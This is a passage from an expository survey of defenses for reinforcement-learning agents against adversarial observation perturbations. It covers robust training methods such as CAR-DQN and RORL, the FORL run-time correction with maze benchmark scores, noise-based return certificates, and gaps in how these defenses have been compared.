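Robust training has improved since SA-DQN (2020) and WocaR (2022). Haoran Li and colleagues introduced CAR-DQN in 2024. They assumed that small perturbations do not change which action is best, and proved that under this assumption one policy can be optimal both with and without an attack, so robustness need not reduce clean return. To approximate that policy, CAR-DQN trains the value network to reduce its largest errors instead of its average error.

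The assumption is plausible for pixel noise in Pong, where changing the brightness by a few steps can't change where the ball appears. It fails in Gridworld at a budget of 0.5, where a shifted position can put the agent on the other side of the bomb. CAR-DQN's theory therefore applies in much the same situations as purification, and in other situations an agent still needs to use past observations or act cautiously.

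For continuous actions, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, by Kosuke Nakanishi and colleagues (June 2025), removes the main inefficiency of ATLA. ATLA needs about twice as many environment steps as ordinary training because the agent and the attacker each learn from separate steps. Whatever the agent gains, the attacker loses, so the attacker's value in any state is the agent's value under that attack with the sign reversed. An agent that estimates its own value under attack therefore doesn't need a separately trained attacker.

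They also soften the attacker. Instead of always showing the worst observation within ε, it chooses at random and pays a penalty for straying from a uniform choice. If KL measures the distance and no other terms apply, the best strategy for this attacker is

ν(ŝ | s) ∝ exp(−Q(s, ŝ) / α),

where Q(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected return when it acts on ŝ in the true state s, and α is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the attacker can show one reading that leaves the agent with a return of 10 and another that leaves it with 8. With α = 1, it shows the more harmful reading 88% of the time. With α = 10, it does so only 55% of the time. The agent can compute this attack from its own value estimates and past experience, and after training it still runs a single policy network.

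Robust offline training need not be slow either. *RORL* (2022) reports that its method takes slightly less time per 1,000 training steps than CQL, an ordinary offline method, on a Tesla V100 graphics card.

An engineer can also combine robust training with a correction at run time. Ada and colleagues applied FORL, their method for unknown constant offsets, to four policies. The table shows average scores in two maze2d tasks.

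| Policy | Medium, no correction | Medium, FORL | Large, no correction | Large, FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 8.3 | 25.8 | 3.0 | 34.4 |
| IQL | 9.6 | 29.5 | 2.9 | 29.1 |
| Diffusion QL | 10.0 | 74.1 | 3.5 | 38.8 |
| RORL | 50.0 | 97.0 | 2.8 | 71.9 |

In the medium maze, RORL without any correction does better than TD3+BC or IQL with FORL. In the large maze, RORL fails on its own, but once FORL has removed most of the offset, it does nearly twice as well as the next-best policy, perhaps because RORL can tolerate the small error that remains. RORL may also be a better policy in these mazes regardless of how accurate its observations are.

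FORL seems to lose little performance when observations are accurate, since it matched the uncorrected policy with the offsets set to zero. At a quarter of the full offset, the uncorrected policy's score dropped sharply, while FORL's declined gradually.

### Which defenses come with a certificate

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change an agent's action or push its return below some value. Unlike a test score, it covers attacks within that budget that nobody has thought of.

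RADIAL's bounds certify a single decision when they show that no perturbation within ε could have changed it. If every decision in a run is certified, the run goes exactly as it would have without an attack. If a decision isn't certified, a perturbation within ε may or may not be able to change it.

CARRL, which Lütjens and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses similar bounds to choose the action. For each action, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's Q-value over all states within ε of the observation, then takes the action with the highest bound. It therefore chooses actions pessimistically without a belief set. It covers every state in range, rather than BP-DQN's 30 guesses, but can't use history to rule any out. The guarantee also applies to the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong.

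Other methods certify the return itself by adding Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy sees it. The noise makes the true and perturbed observations hard to tell apart, so a small perturbation can only slightly change how likely each course of events is. A simple version of the argument has three steps:

1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ‖δ‖ the square root of the sum of all squared changes the attacker makes during the run.
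2. The attack can then change the probability of any set of runs by at most ‖δ‖ / (2σ).
3. If returns lie between 0 and 100, the average return can fall by at most 100 times that amount.

With noise of σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ = 0.1, an agent that averages 90 with the noise but no attack is guaranteed to average at least 80 under attack. The CROP (2022) and ReCePS (2024) frameworks use such noise and calculate tighter bounds.

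In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (September 2026), Tong Li, Saunak Kumar Panda and Yisha Xiang extend ReCePS to agents that should avoid bad runs, and not only do well on average. They certify the quantity

(1/β) ln E[exp(βG)],

where G is the return and a negative β penalizes variation. Suppose a policy returns 100 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Its average is 90, but with β = −0.05 this quantity is only about 45. A policy that always returns 80 keeps its 80 and is the better choice.

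Li, Panda and Xiang also found that training an agent to be risk-averse generally raised the return they could certify, especially for larger perturbations. Beyond some point, more risk aversion lowered the certified return because the policy became too cautious.

These certificates limit the total change to the readings over a whole run, whereas the ε in most attack experiments limits the change to each reading at each step. In Hopper, an attacker who changes 11 readings by 0.075 for 1,000 steps reaches a total of 0.075 × √11,000 ≈ 7.9. With σ = 0.5, the simple argument gives no guarantee once the total reaches 1. The certificates are therefore useful against an attacker who strikes rarely or very lightly, but offer little assurance against the constant attacks in the published tests.

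None of the denoising defenses in the table has a certified return. Sun and Zheng's bound is for their table-based algorithm, and it is usually too loose to rule out any return. In principle, the noise argument extends to denoisers, because it holds for any policy and a denoiser can be counted as part of the policy. A good denoiser might raise the certified return by helping the policy cope with the added noise.

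But the noise in DP-DQN is much too weak to hide the perturbation, so the argument gives no guarantee even for one decision. An attack that changes all 7,056 pixels by one brightness step has a Euclidean length of √7,056 = 84 steps. The fast version was trained with noise that has a standard deviation of 5 steps, so the perturbation of a single screen is almost 17 standard deviations long.

### Comparisons that are missing

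Sun and Zheng's experiments are the only ones here that compare a denoising defense with several training-based defenses on the same machine, with the same tasks and attacks. The experiments cover two Atari games and a small map, and do not include CAR-DQN as a baseline. Sun and Zheng do not report a training time for RADIAL.

Results on simulated robots are even harder to compare, and they can't be used to rank DMBP against ATLA or the 2025 off-policy method. In DMBP's tests, Yang and Xu add perturbations to raw sensor readings, while Zhang and colleagues first rescale each reading by its usual spread. If a joint's speed typically varies by 5 units, an ε of 0.1 means a change of 0.1 in DMBP's tests and 0.5 in tests that rescale the readings. DMBP's policies learned from a fixed dataset, while ATLA's learned by trial and error. DMBP also faced the best of 20 random perturbations, a far weaker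 search than the trained attackers used against ATLA.

How well a denoiser works depends on the setting. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) presents CaDiff, which removes noise from observations and rewards and learns to treat states alike if they lead to similar outcomes. In six environments, it improved returns by at least 14% over SAC, a standard method without a defense, and by at least 29% over DMBP. If these are the smallest gains in any environment, then DMBP must have scored at least about 12% below SAC wherever CaDiff led SAC by only 14%. DMBP was built for policies that learned from clean data, which is a very different setting from a test with noisy rewards.
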